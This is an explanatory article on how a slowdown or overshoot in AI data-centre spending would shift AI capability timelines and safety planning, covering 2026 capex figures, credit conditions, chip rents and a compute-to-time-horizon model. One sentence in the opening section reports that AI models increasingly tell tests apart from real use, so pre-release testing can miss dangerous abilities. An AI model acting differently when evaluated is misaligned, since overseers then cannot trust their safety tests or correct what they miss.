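# How an AI spending slowdown or overshoot would change AI safety and governance strategy

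## How does AI spending affect AI safety?

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or by acting in ways nobody intended. AI governance is the part of that effort carried out through laws, standards and institutions. People who do this work plan around forecasts. A researcher who expects AI to be able to run a laboratory in ten years will pick different problems from one who expects it in two, and a legislator who writes a rule for "large" models has to guess how large models will be when the rule applies. Most such forecasts include an assumption about how much companies will spend on chips and data centres.

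Accountants call this spending capital expenditure, or capex, because it buys long-lived assets. The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, raised their capex from $416 billion in 2025 to about $777 billion in 2026, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. If they now spend more or less than forecasters expect, or build capacity that customers will not pay for, safety plans may be based on the wrong dates and the wrong list of companies.

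### From money to risk

Several steps lie between a company's budget and the danger from an AI system, and there is slack in each of them.

The money first buys hardware. AI chips are processors specialised for doing huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, and companies install them by the thousand in data centres. One chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. A company without enough electricity therefore cannot use all the chips it has bought. Working chips provide compute, which means computing capacity or the number of calculations that go into a task. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

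AI companies divide their compute among three uses. Training compute is used to make a model. The developer runs vast amounts of text, images and other data through the model and adjusts its internal connections when it makes mistakes. Inference compute runs the finished model when someone uses it. Models that work through a problem in written steps before answering need more of it. Research compute is used for experiments, artificial training data and models that customers never see. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and the other two uses combined.

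The training run that produces a released model accounts for a small part of a lab's spending on research and development compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies' spending on this compute with the estimated cost of their final runs. The final runs made up about 10% of the total at OpenAI, 12% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, another Chinese developer. A lab with a smaller budget could therefore protect its next big model for a while by cutting experiments, but this would weaken later models somewhat.

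Developers who use more compute to train larger models on more data have generally got better models. The training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Capability also depends on algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of compute yields with the training methods and data used. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this efficiency improves roughly two to six times a year. It gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which outperformed the earlier GPT-4.5 on a range of tests although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute.

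Analysts combine the two influences in one quantity, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen base year. If a lab trains this year's model with five times last year's compute, and its methods have become three times as efficient, its effective compute has risen fifteenfold. If the lab's budget had allowed no increase in training compute, effective compute would still have tripled. Capability can therefore still improve during a spending freeze, though how much the freeze would slow progress is harder to establish and needs separate evidence.

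Finally, AI capabilities determine how soon safeguards have to work. Bengio and colleagues recount that in 2025 several developers released new models with extra protections because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Developers would probably have reached that point sooner with more compute and later with less. Safety preparations do not automatically keep pace with capabilities. Evidence about risks accumulates slowly, and models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testing before release can miss a dangerous ability.

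Once an AI capability exists, it gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics had fallen five to ten times a year. At that rate, a task that costs $100 one year would cost $10 to $20 the next. Some of that decline presumably comes from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins as well as better methods. Heavy spending on the largest models mainly affects when an ability first appears, and falling prices then put it within reach of people with far smaller budgets.

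### Who pays whom

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, own very little of the hardware they use. When a software firm pays Anthropic for access to its model Claude, Anthropic passes much of the money on to the companies that house the chips, which include hyperscalers such as Amazon and Google and neoclouds such as CoreWeave. Neoclouds are younger firms that rent out AI chips they have usually bought with borrowed money. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

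Other labs have more direct access to hardware. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to parent companies that own very large numbers of chips. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its own data centres in Memphis, and SpaceX now rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google.

The cloud companies pay the chip makers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia designed the chips behind more than 66% of the AI computing capacity in use in late 2025. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres. TSMC, whose plants are mostly in Taiwan, manufactures chips for nearly all of these designers. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply the fast memory that is the most expensive part of an AI chip. All of these suppliers need time to expand, which limits what extra money can achieve in the short term.

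The builders turn to lenders because their own income no longer covers construction. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle would exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*). A company past that point has to run down its savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building at the same rate. Neoclouds depended on borrowing from the beginning.

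If growth in total AI spending slowed, OpenAI and Anthropic could still keep expanding their compute for some time by taking a larger share of the world's supply. The five best-equipped labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest served smaller developers, cloud customers and uses such as the systems that choose what appears in an Instagram feed. In Epoch AI's illustration, two labs that start with 20% of the world's compute and expand it a third faster than everyone else would hold about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry does.

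AI spending also leads to more spending, because better models attract customers and investors, whose money pays for more compute. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and in April the company signed for several more gigawatts of capacity. But Bengio and colleagues say companies may cut their investments sharply if they fail to bring in revenue, and further gains in capability would then depend more on better methods.

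### Falling shares, tight credit and empty data centres

Commentators often call any bad financial news about AI "the bubble bursting". The phrase covers at least five different events, which affect compute differently.

When an AI company's share price falls, its existing chips keep running. The price can even fall because the company plans to build more. Meta's shares dropped more than 6% in after-hours trading in April 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, because the company had raised its spending plan for the year to nearly double what it spent in 2025. A long slump could still reduce construction later, since a company raises less money from selling stock when its share price is low.

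In a credit squeeze, lenders charge more or refuse to lend, which would hurt neoclouds first. A hyperscaler with large profits can keep building for longer, but it has less cash to spare now that its building costs roughly match its cash flow.

A shortfall is infrastructure spending below what forecasters projected, even if spending is still growing, and an overshoot is spending above that projection. Both must be measured against a dated forecast, because forecasters often revise their projections. In May 2026 the market research firm TrendForce (2026) expected the capital expenditure of nine large cloud companies to grow 79% that year. By August its forecast for the major cloud companies was 98%, as reported in Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026). Growth of 90% would be an overshoot by the May forecast but a shortfall by the August one.

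An accounting change can also make spending appear to fall short. Microsoft lowered its stated 2026 capital expenditure from $190 billion to about $175 billion, but according to CFO Dive, the reduction came from a change in how it accounts for buildings and leases, and its plans were largely unchanged.

An overbuild is more computing capacity than customers will pay for at prices that cover its cost, regardless of how much was forecast. It would show up in the rental market, where owners with idle chips would cut their prices. In the first half of 2026, rental prices rose instead. Epoch AI noted an increase of about 30% in the hourly price of AI chips, and Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) described soaring rents even for four-year-old Nvidia H100s.

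A bust is a sharp fall in AI investment together with failures, defaults or forced sales. Companies can fall short of a forecast for years without a bust.

AI spending can overshoot a company's plans without leading to an overbuild, in which capacity exceeds demand. In July 2026, for example, Amazon raised its planned capital expenditure for the year from $200 billion to $220 billion. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that even this would not provide enough capacity to meet demand in 2026 or, he believed, in 2027 (Fortune, 2026).

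An overshoot can nonetheless cause an overbuild, because construction takes time. The largest data centres, which draw a gigawatt of power, take about two years to build according to Epoch AI, so demand may have changed by the time a company opens one it ordered to serve today's customers. If many companies order at once and demand then grows more slowly than they hoped, the new capacity opens at the same time and rents fall. Owners who borrowed can no longer pay their interest, lenders stop lending, and the overbuild ends in a bust. This can also happen without an overshoot, if companies spend what was forecast but too few customers appear.

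### Stock and flow

The compute that labs can use at any moment comes from several years of purchases. A drop in annual capital expenditure therefore slows the growth of that compute but does not shrink it, unless chips wear out or owners retire them faster than new ones arrive.

Chips also improve. For example, a company might own 100 units of compute and spend $100 billion a year on more, which buys another 100 units in the first year. This example assumes that hardware gives 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year and that no chips are retired.

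| Year | Budget | New compute | Stock at year's end | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100bn | 100 | 200 | 2.0× |
| 2 | $100bn | 140 | 340 | 1.7× |
| 3 | $100bn | 196 | 536 | 1.6× |
| 4 | $100bn | 274 | 810 | 1.5× |

On a flat budget, the company buys 1.4 times as much new compute each year as the year before, and its stock quadruples between the end of the first year and the end of the fourth. It could cut its budget by 29% in any one year and still add as much compute as it did the year before. But its stock grows by a smaller factor each year, approaching 1.4. That would be a severe slowdown for a lab that has been quadrupling its compute annually, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025.

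The figure of 1.4 is somewhat cautious compared with recent growth. Epoch AI estimates that the compute a dollar buys grew 49% a year from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 36% to 66%. It barely grew until mid-2024, then rose rapidly as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The assumption of a flat budget is close to the consensus forecast that Vanguard charts, in which hyperscalers spend between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion in every year from 2027 to 2030. If the compute a dollar buys kept growing by a factor of 1.4 a year and chips kept the same share of the budget, the 2030 budget would buy about three times as much new compute as the 2027 budget.

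Spending can also rise without adding compute. Suppose a server costs $100,000, of which $30,000 is memory. If the price of memory triples, the same server costs $160,000, and the buyer's capital expenditure rises by 60% for the same amount of compute.

Something like this happened in 2026. According to Evertiq, TrendForce expected server memory contract prices to rise about 270% over the year and memory to take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital expenditure. It attributed roughly $25 billion of Microsoft's original $190 billion plan to more expensive components. Jassy attributed Amazon's extra $20 billion to higher memory costs, although CTech reported them as only one of the main reasons. Epoch AI's estimates of compute per dollar stop at the end of 2025, before most of this increase, so buyers in 2026 may well have got less compute per dollar than the trend implies.

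A record spending figure is more likely to overstate how much compute and capability is on the way when parts are scarce. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest chip designers used more than 90% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor. When buyers spend more in such a tight market, part of the money goes into higher prices until suppliers can expand.

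### Three scenarios

Most of the ways the forecasts could be wrong fall into three cases. One case can also follow another, since an overshoot may be the start of a bust a few years later.

| Scenario | What happens to spending | What happens to compute | The safety question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall | It grows more slowly than projected, levels off or declines, without widespread failures | The stock keeps growing, but more slowly than labs planned | Would researchers and governments gain time that they could put to good use? |
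| Bust after overbuild | It collapses after capacity outruns paying demand; borrowers default and owners sell at a loss | Few new chips arrive, while those already installed remain | Who would control the leftover compute, and who would still pay for safety work? |
| Spending overshoot | It runs above projections | The stock grows faster than planned, unless higher prices absorb the money | Could safeguards and laws be ready for capabilities that arrive ahead of schedule? |

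## Is AI spending slowing down or still beating forecasts?

In early December 2026, AI spending for the year was well above forecasts made that spring, but analysts were cutting their forecasts for later years. They cut most deeply for neoclouds, which build with borrowed money, and only slightly for most hyperscalers.

### A record year

Five companies planned to spend a combined total of up to $828 billion in 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, took each company's figure from company results at the end of October. Other totals differ, mostly because each analyst counts different companies.

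TrendForce counts nine companies, adding Oracle and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu but leaving out SpaceX. In October it forecast that the nine would spend $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). These figures imply that the nine spent about $465 billion in 2025. In May, TrendForce expected 79% growth in 2026, so its forecast for the year has since risen by roughly $125 billion.

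Some of that money buys no additional compute. In October TrendForce also raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60%, which adds almost $100 billion to that year's total. 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026) gives TrendForce's main reasons: complete servers were getting more expensive, shortages were raising quoted component prices, and some suppliers wanted payment in advance. If Amazon prepays in 2027 for memory that arrives in 2028, its 2027 spending rises and its 2028 spending falls, but it ends up with the same number of servers.

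Even so, older projections look low. In November 2024, industry estimates for building AI data centres ranged from $1 trillion to $9 trillion over a decade, according to Parekh's *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (2026). If TrendForce is right about 2026, the nine companies it covers will have spent about $1.4 trillion in two years. That total includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but the low end of the 2024 range is clearly out of date. The high end may be out of date too, since one model puts investment in the United States alone at $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, according to EconoTimes' *Five Cloud Firms Face a Projected $93.4 Billion Cash Flow Gap* (2026).

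Forecasters were more accurate about where the money would come from. *Financing the AI boom*, published in January 2026 by the Bank for International Settlements (which serves the world's central banks), predicted that AI companies would have to borrow to pay for construction.

### Less cash and dearer credit

Free cash flow is the cash a company has left from its operations after paying for capital expenditure. In the third quarter of 2026, it was negative at all of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's list except Microsoft. *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026) reported in August that the credit rating agency S&P Global Ratings expects free cash flow to be negative at all five companies and Oracle in both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery before 2029.

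Lenders became more cautious during the autumn. Worldwide AI debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh. Two months are weak evidence of a trend, because a few very large bond sales can dominate a single month, but other signs pointed the same way. In October the price of one of CoreWeave's unsecured bonds fell so far that it yielded more than 15%, a level at which investors are seriously worried about default. SB Energy, a SoftBank-controlled developer that has yet to complete a data centre, put its stock market listing on hold. Firmus Grid, an Australian company backed by Nvidia, also postponed or suspended a listing, according to *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026).

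New American export limits aim to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips through data centres in Southeast Asia. DIGITIMES's *中國客戶成放貸詛咒 雲端新勢力風光恐不再* (2026) reports that the limits have made it harder for some neoclouds to get loans.

The hyperscalers could still borrow, but at a higher cost. In a letter to members of the European Parliament on 6 November, Lagarde (2026), the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), wrote that the hyperscalers' large bond issues had raised their borrowing costs in both dollars and euros. Euro area investors had nonetheless absorbed the new bonds smoothly.

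Twelve days later, the bank published a more worried assessment. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that AI companies' share prices "depend on very ambitious earnings expectations" while the companies' debts keep growing, and that circular financing makes the underlying demand hard to gauge. In circular financing, a chip maker invests in a customer or lends it money, and the customer uses the money to buy the chip maker's products. The sale counts as revenue, but nobody can tell whether the customer would have bought as many chips with its own money.

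The ECB also counted commitments that do not yet appear as debt. A hyperscaler can agree to rent a data centre that another company will build, and the builder then borrows against the promised rent. Under American accounting rules, the hyperscaler does not record the lease as a liability until the building comes into use. *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the ECB's estimate that these off-balance-sheet commitments exceeded $4 trillion in the second quarter of 2026 at eight companies, including Nvidia, Broadcom and Anthropic. The US Federal Reserve, using a different method, found more than $3 trillion at seven companies.

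Because of these commitments, spending figures are slow to reflect a fall in demand. A company that has signed a long lease has to pay even if its customers leave, so it may keep adding capacity for a year or two after demand weakens. The overbuild would then be larger than if the company could have stopped.

Slok (2026), in a paper for an ECB forum, argues that a sudden run is less likely now that pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds provide much of the money. These lenders can wait decades for repayment, whereas depositors can empty a bank in days. This is a good reason to worry less about panic, but a lender can still lose money if its borrower has no tenants.

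### The autumn sell-off

Share prices fell sharply twice. On 30 October the technology-heavy Nasdaq index dropped 2.9%, and the companies in the narrower Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in value. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the fall partly to the size of the spending plans and partly to a poor sales outlook from the chip maker Intel.

The second fall, in the week ending 20 November, was larger. The Nasdaq lost 10% in its worst week since 2020, and its companies lost over $4 trillion in market value. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) describes several causes that had little to do with demand for AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over a personal scandal, the Federal Reserve was still raising interest rates, and Anthropic's stock market debut, the largest ever, was testing how much investors would pay. Nvidia had just reported quarterly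 revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier. Share futures rebounded on 23 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated Huang the same day.

The sell-off is therefore poor evidence that AI companies were about to build less. It matters more for companies that need to sell shares to keep building, and for neoclouds that rely on Nvidia's support. Nvidia, which has backed some of its customers' data centre loans, now says it will be "disciplined and selective" about doing so.

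### Delayed projects and lower forecasts

The evidence from construction sites is more direct. The data firm RegLayer counted at least 47 large American data centre projects that were delayed, were withdrawn or failed to get approval in 2026, a count it calls conservative. The research firm Bernstein judged in October that only about 35% of the planned American pipeline was credible, Parekh reports. Developers often announce more than they can build, so the other 65% is not all lost capacity, and careful forecasts probably never included some of it.

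In November the research firm SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of worldwide spending on AI chips in 2030 to $923 billion. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) attributes the cut to tighter finance, delays to 5.8 gigawatts of American data centre capacity, and slower growth in frontier labs' new recurring revenue. The last reason deserves the most attention because it concerns demand, while most of the other bad news is about how hard it has become to build.

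Bloomberg Intelligence made the largest cut in early December. It now expects neoclouds to spend $754.8 billion from 2027 to 2030, about 40% less than its earlier forecast of $1.27 trillion, according to 中财网's *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026). That lowers the average from about $318 billion a year to $189 billion. Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecasts much less for Microsoft (11%) and Amazon (2%).

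*新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成 AI資料中心擴建腳步放緩* (何, 2026), a summary of the Taipei Times's report, gives the analysts' reasons. Builders were struggling with construction, permits and finance, high yields on US government bonds had made borrowing more expensive, and politicians had turned to tighter control of data centres after the November elections. Mandeep Singh, one of the analysts, said almost all the conditions that favoured rapid expansion until mid-2026 had since weakened.

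The cut removes about $515 billion over four years, roughly a third of what TrendForce expects its nine companies to spend in 2027 alone. But the two groups are linked. Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all rent capacity from CoreWeave, and Anthropic has a $45 billion agreement with the neocloud Nscale, which Anthropic can leave if a large project in West Virginia is late. When a neocloud cancels a data centre, a hyperscaler or lab may lose compute it was counting on.

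Bloomberg Intelligence still expects combined spending by neoclouds and hyperscalers to grow, by about 40% in 2027 and a high single-digit percentage in 2028. The forecasts for 2027 are hard to compare, but all of them are above 2026 levels.

| Forecaster | Date | What it covers | Forecast for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evercore, Bank of America | April 2026 | AI-related capital expenditure | About $1 trillion |
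| S&P Global Ratings | August 2026 | AI infrastructure, in a study of six American companies | Above $1.3 trillion |
| TrendForce | October 2026 | Nine American and Chinese cloud companies | Above $1.5 trillion, up 60% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | December 2026 | Neoclouds and hyperscalers | Up about 40% |

S&P already assumed in its August models that capital expenditure would grow more slowly from about 2028, as revenue from AI picked up. If growth slows on that schedule, spending will not have fallen short of S&P's forecast.

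### Sold-out chips

While analysts were cutting their forecasts, the companies that rent out chips had almost none to spare. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in November that the company's capacity was largely sold out through 2027. Thoelcke (2026) reports in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* that prices for CoreWeave's older Nvidia chips had risen 30% to 50% in one quarter. Oracle had 97.9% of its AI chips in use and was renewing expired contracts at 20% higher prices.

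Rents reflect the market for chips that exist now, while spending forecasts depend on how many more companies will be able to finance, power and install. Suppose a neocloud has rented out every chip it owns and wants to build a $10 billion data centre, borrowing $8 billion of the cost. At 8% interest it pays $640 million in the first year, and at 15% it pays $1.2 billion. The higher rate may make the project unprofitable, in which case the company will drop it even though customers are waiting. A missing grid connection or permit would also stop the project. Because the cancellation makes chips scarcer, it can raise rents on existing chips while lowering the spending forecast.

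Data centres that are full now could also turn out to be overbuilt later. According to Parekh, CoreWeave signs leases of 15 years or more on its buildings but rents the capacity to customers for shorter periods. It could be sold out through 2027 and still be unable to find tenants at a good price in 2032. Investors are still willing to fund it. 中财网's *AI资本支出预期大幅下调 新云股集体承压* (2026) reports that the trading firm Jane Street agreed to invest another $3 billion in CoreWeave on the day CoreWeave's shares fell in response to the Bloomberg Intelligence forecast.

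### Which scenario fits?

Spending in 2026 exceeds every forecast made in the spring, though the overshoot in compute is smaller because prices rose. Project delays, a fall in debt issuance, and forecast cuts by SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg Intelligence all suggest that spending after 2026 will fall short of what analysts expected in mid-2026. The shortfall would mainly affect neoclouds, and total spending would still grow.

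The case for a bust rests on weak points in the industry's finances, such as negative cash flow, bonds priced for default and trillions of dollars in commitments. By early December these had not led to widespread failures or forced sales. Rising rents suggest that the industry has not overbuilt yet.

It is still unclear why forecasts for later years are falling. If the obstacles are money, power and permits, demand is intact, and richer companies may take over the sites that neoclouds abandon. If the labs' slower revenue growth is the start of a trend, demand is weakening, and the capacity now under construction could open half empty. Spending would fall in both cases, but rents would stay high if builders cannot build and fall if demand weakens. Circular financing could delay that fall in rents, because some tenants are paying with their suppliers' money.

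## How far would slower or faster spending move AI capabilities?

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) finds that if a lab's compute grew half as fast, its AI models would improve half as fast. This result assumes that compute, not researchers' labour, limits how quickly AI methods improve. That assumption looks less reliable now that AI systems do part of the research.

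The paper measures capability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

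### From compute growth to longer tasks

The theory needs seven symbols.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Y | Time horizon at 50% reliability |
| C | Training compute |
| E | Experimental compute, which researchers use to try out new methods |
| A | Algorithmic efficiency, as a multiplier on training compute |
| λ (lambda) | How strongly extra experimental compute speeds up the improvement of methods |
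| β (beta) | How quickly further improvements get harder to find |
| γ (gamma) | The percentage rise in the horizon when effective compute rises by 1% |

The first equation links the horizon to effective compute, A × C:

Y = F(A × C)

F is whatever function turns effective compute into a horizon. At this stage it can have almost any shape.

The second equation describes how methods improve. Economists use the same form for the way research produces ideas in general:

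rate of increase of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth of A, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. More experiments raise that growth, and past progress lowers it, because researchers find the easy improvements first. A can therefore keep growing at a steady percentage only if E^λ rises as fast as A^β, which gives:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

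The International AI Safety Report claims that progress would depend more on better methods if companies cut their investments. If finding better methods depends on experimental compute, those methods would also arrive more slowly, because researchers could run fewer experiments than they had planned. Methods would still improve if experimental compute stopped growing, but by a smaller percentage each year.

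The growth of the horizon then follows from the growth of its two ingredients:

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Suppose that training and experiments each keep a constant share of the lab's research and development compute. Both then grow at the same rate as the total, g, and the equation becomes:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Because the horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant too. The horizon's growth rate is then a fixed multiple of g, the growth rate of compute. They estimate γ at about 0.454 and use an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, which makes the multiple about 0.89. For a lab that quadruples its research and development compute every year, the formula gives a horizon doubling time of just under seven months, close to the trend METR had measured.

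They also checked whether γ is constant, using Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model families. Within each family, the developer trained models of several sizes with the same methods but different amounts of compute. A is therefore fixed within a family, so if γ is constant, a log-log plot of horizon against compute should be a straight line with slope γ. They estimated most of the horizons from scores on other tests. Fitting a single shared slope to 30 data points gave an R² of 0.906, where 1 would mean that all the points lay exactly on parallel lines.

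The lines flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so some sizes used their training compute less efficiently than others. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

The fit is good, but it covers only two families of models, and the researchers do not consider it decisive. It also tests only the first half of the theory. The fit would be the same if clever researchers, rather than compute for experiments, had improved A over time.

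### Slower and faster growth

"Half the growth rate" has a precise meaning here. A lab whose compute quadruples every year would, at half the rate, take two years to quadruple it, so its compute would double each year. Raising the rate by half would turn fourfold growth into eightfold. With a seven-month doubling time for the horizon, the theory gives:

- 14 months if compute growth halves (7 ÷ 0.5)
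- about 4.7 months if compute growth rises by half (7 ÷ 1.5)

A flat budget would have a larger effect than either. In the earlier flat-budget example, the compute stock eventually grows 1.4-fold a year, about a quarter of the growth rate of a lab that quadruples its compute each year. The doubling time would lengthen from seven months to about 29.

Analysts now expect a milder shortfall. If spending rose 106% every year, as TrendForce forecast for 2026, the amount of new compute would grow about 2.9-fold a year. At the 40% growth Bloomberg Intelligence forecasts for 2027, it would grow about twofold. If the slower growth lasted, a seven-month doubling time would become about 11 months. The 11-month figure is rough because the two firms count different companies and rising memory prices absorbed part of the 2026 spending. Frontier labs could soften the effect by taking a larger share of the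 world's compute.

Whitfill and colleagues based their own forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in 2025. In these projections, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They forecast that an AI able to complete one-month tasks half the time will arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend had continued. For 80% reliability on the same tasks, the delay is seven years.

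A slowdown delays a milestone more if the milestone requires higher reliability. An AI's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon reaches any given task length later, and more of the remaining growth falls in the slow period. Suppose compute growth halves at the start of 2028. A milestone that was due at the start of 2029 now needs two years instead of one, so it arrives a year late. A milestone that was due at the start of 2032 needs eight years instead of four, so it arrives four years late. Longer tasks are delayed more for the same reason.

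The delays could be even longer if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real. When the researchers let γ decline as compute grows, the delay in reaching one-week tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

### The same sums with METR's faster trend

More recent measurements imply that the milestones are much closer. METR (2026) revised its test set in January and found a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, for the period since 2023. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR then measured a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. If the trend continued, the best horizon in early December 2026 would be about 60 hours. The table shows what happens if compute growth, and with it the horizon's growth, changes from that point.

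| Compute growth from December 2026 | Doubling time | One-month tasks (167 working hours) | One-year tasks (2,000 working hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 8.6 months | December 2027 | July 2030 |
| Unchanged | 4.3 months | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| Raised by half | 2.9 months | April 2027 | February 2028 |

Halving compute growth would now delay AI that can do one-month tasks by only six months, compared with four years in the 2025 forecast, because that milestone is now so close. It would delay one-year tasks by nearly two years. The table also shows that a slowdown delays milestones by more than an equally plausible speed-up brings them forward, since halving the growth rate doubles the wait, while raising it by half shortens the wait by only a third.

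These dates are much less certain than the intervals between them. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test set contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model. At the top of that range, AI would already have passed the one-month mark in the summer of 2026. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current trend, that would move the dates by about five months.

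Growth in training compute alone also can't explain the faster trend. The horizon grew about 60% faster after 2023 than a seven-month doubling time implies, yet the training compute of leading models has grown at a fairly steady fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to models that reason step by step. If a new training method can raise the growth rate by that much, progress could speed up during a spending slowdown or slow down during a boom.

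### Why a cut takes time to bite

A budget decision takes time to affect AI models, and how long depends on what the company was going to buy. Epoch AI estimated these lead times in 2025, counting from the planning of a project to the release of the resulting model. The table leaves them out and shows compute growth changing immediately.

| What the lab needs | Size of investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
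| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| A new data centre | About $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | About $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | About $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Suppose a cloud company decides in January 2027 not to build a very large data centre that would have opened in early 2029. A lab would then have needed some months to train and test a model there, so the first model affected would be one due in the second half of 2029. Until then, nobody outside the company would see any effect on AI capabilities. The long leases that cloud companies have signed add to this delay.

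Labs can postpone the effect further by moving compute from experiments to training. Epoch AI judged in 2025 that this would let labs keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one to two years, even if their total compute grew more slowly. Labs may have already made part of this shift since then. In the equations above, the shift raises C and lowers E, so the next model improves on schedule but methods improve more slowly afterwards.

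A sudden bust would affect AI capabilities sooner than a gradual shortfall in spending, because companies can stop ordering chips for data centers that are nearly finished. Labs would be without those chips within about half a year.

When chip factories are full, a lab that raises another $50 billion can immediately outbid its rivals for chips, but the industry as a whole gets more only after suppliers expand, which takes two to five years. A spending overshoot that began in 2027 would therefore add little to total compute before 2029, whereas a bust could slow compute growth in the year it began.

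Epoch AI also argued that lengthening lead times would slow the growth of compute even without a crisis. Investors prefer to see the results of one step in spending before they pay for the next, and each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI's compute was worth more than $15 billion in 2025 and was growing 2.2-fold a year. That pace would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected the longer waits to delay it until around 2035.

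There are exceptions. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. The big cloud companies also roughly doubled their spending in 2026. Investors have so far been less patient than the argument assumes.

### When AI does the research

The most serious objection to the Whitfill theory is that it leaves out labour. If AI agents can do the work of researchers, a lab could improve its methods faster without more compute for experiments. In the extreme case, which researchers call a software-only singularity, better AI finds better methods, which produce still better AI, and progress accelerates on existing hardware. Whitfill and colleagues state that their equations assume this cannot happen.

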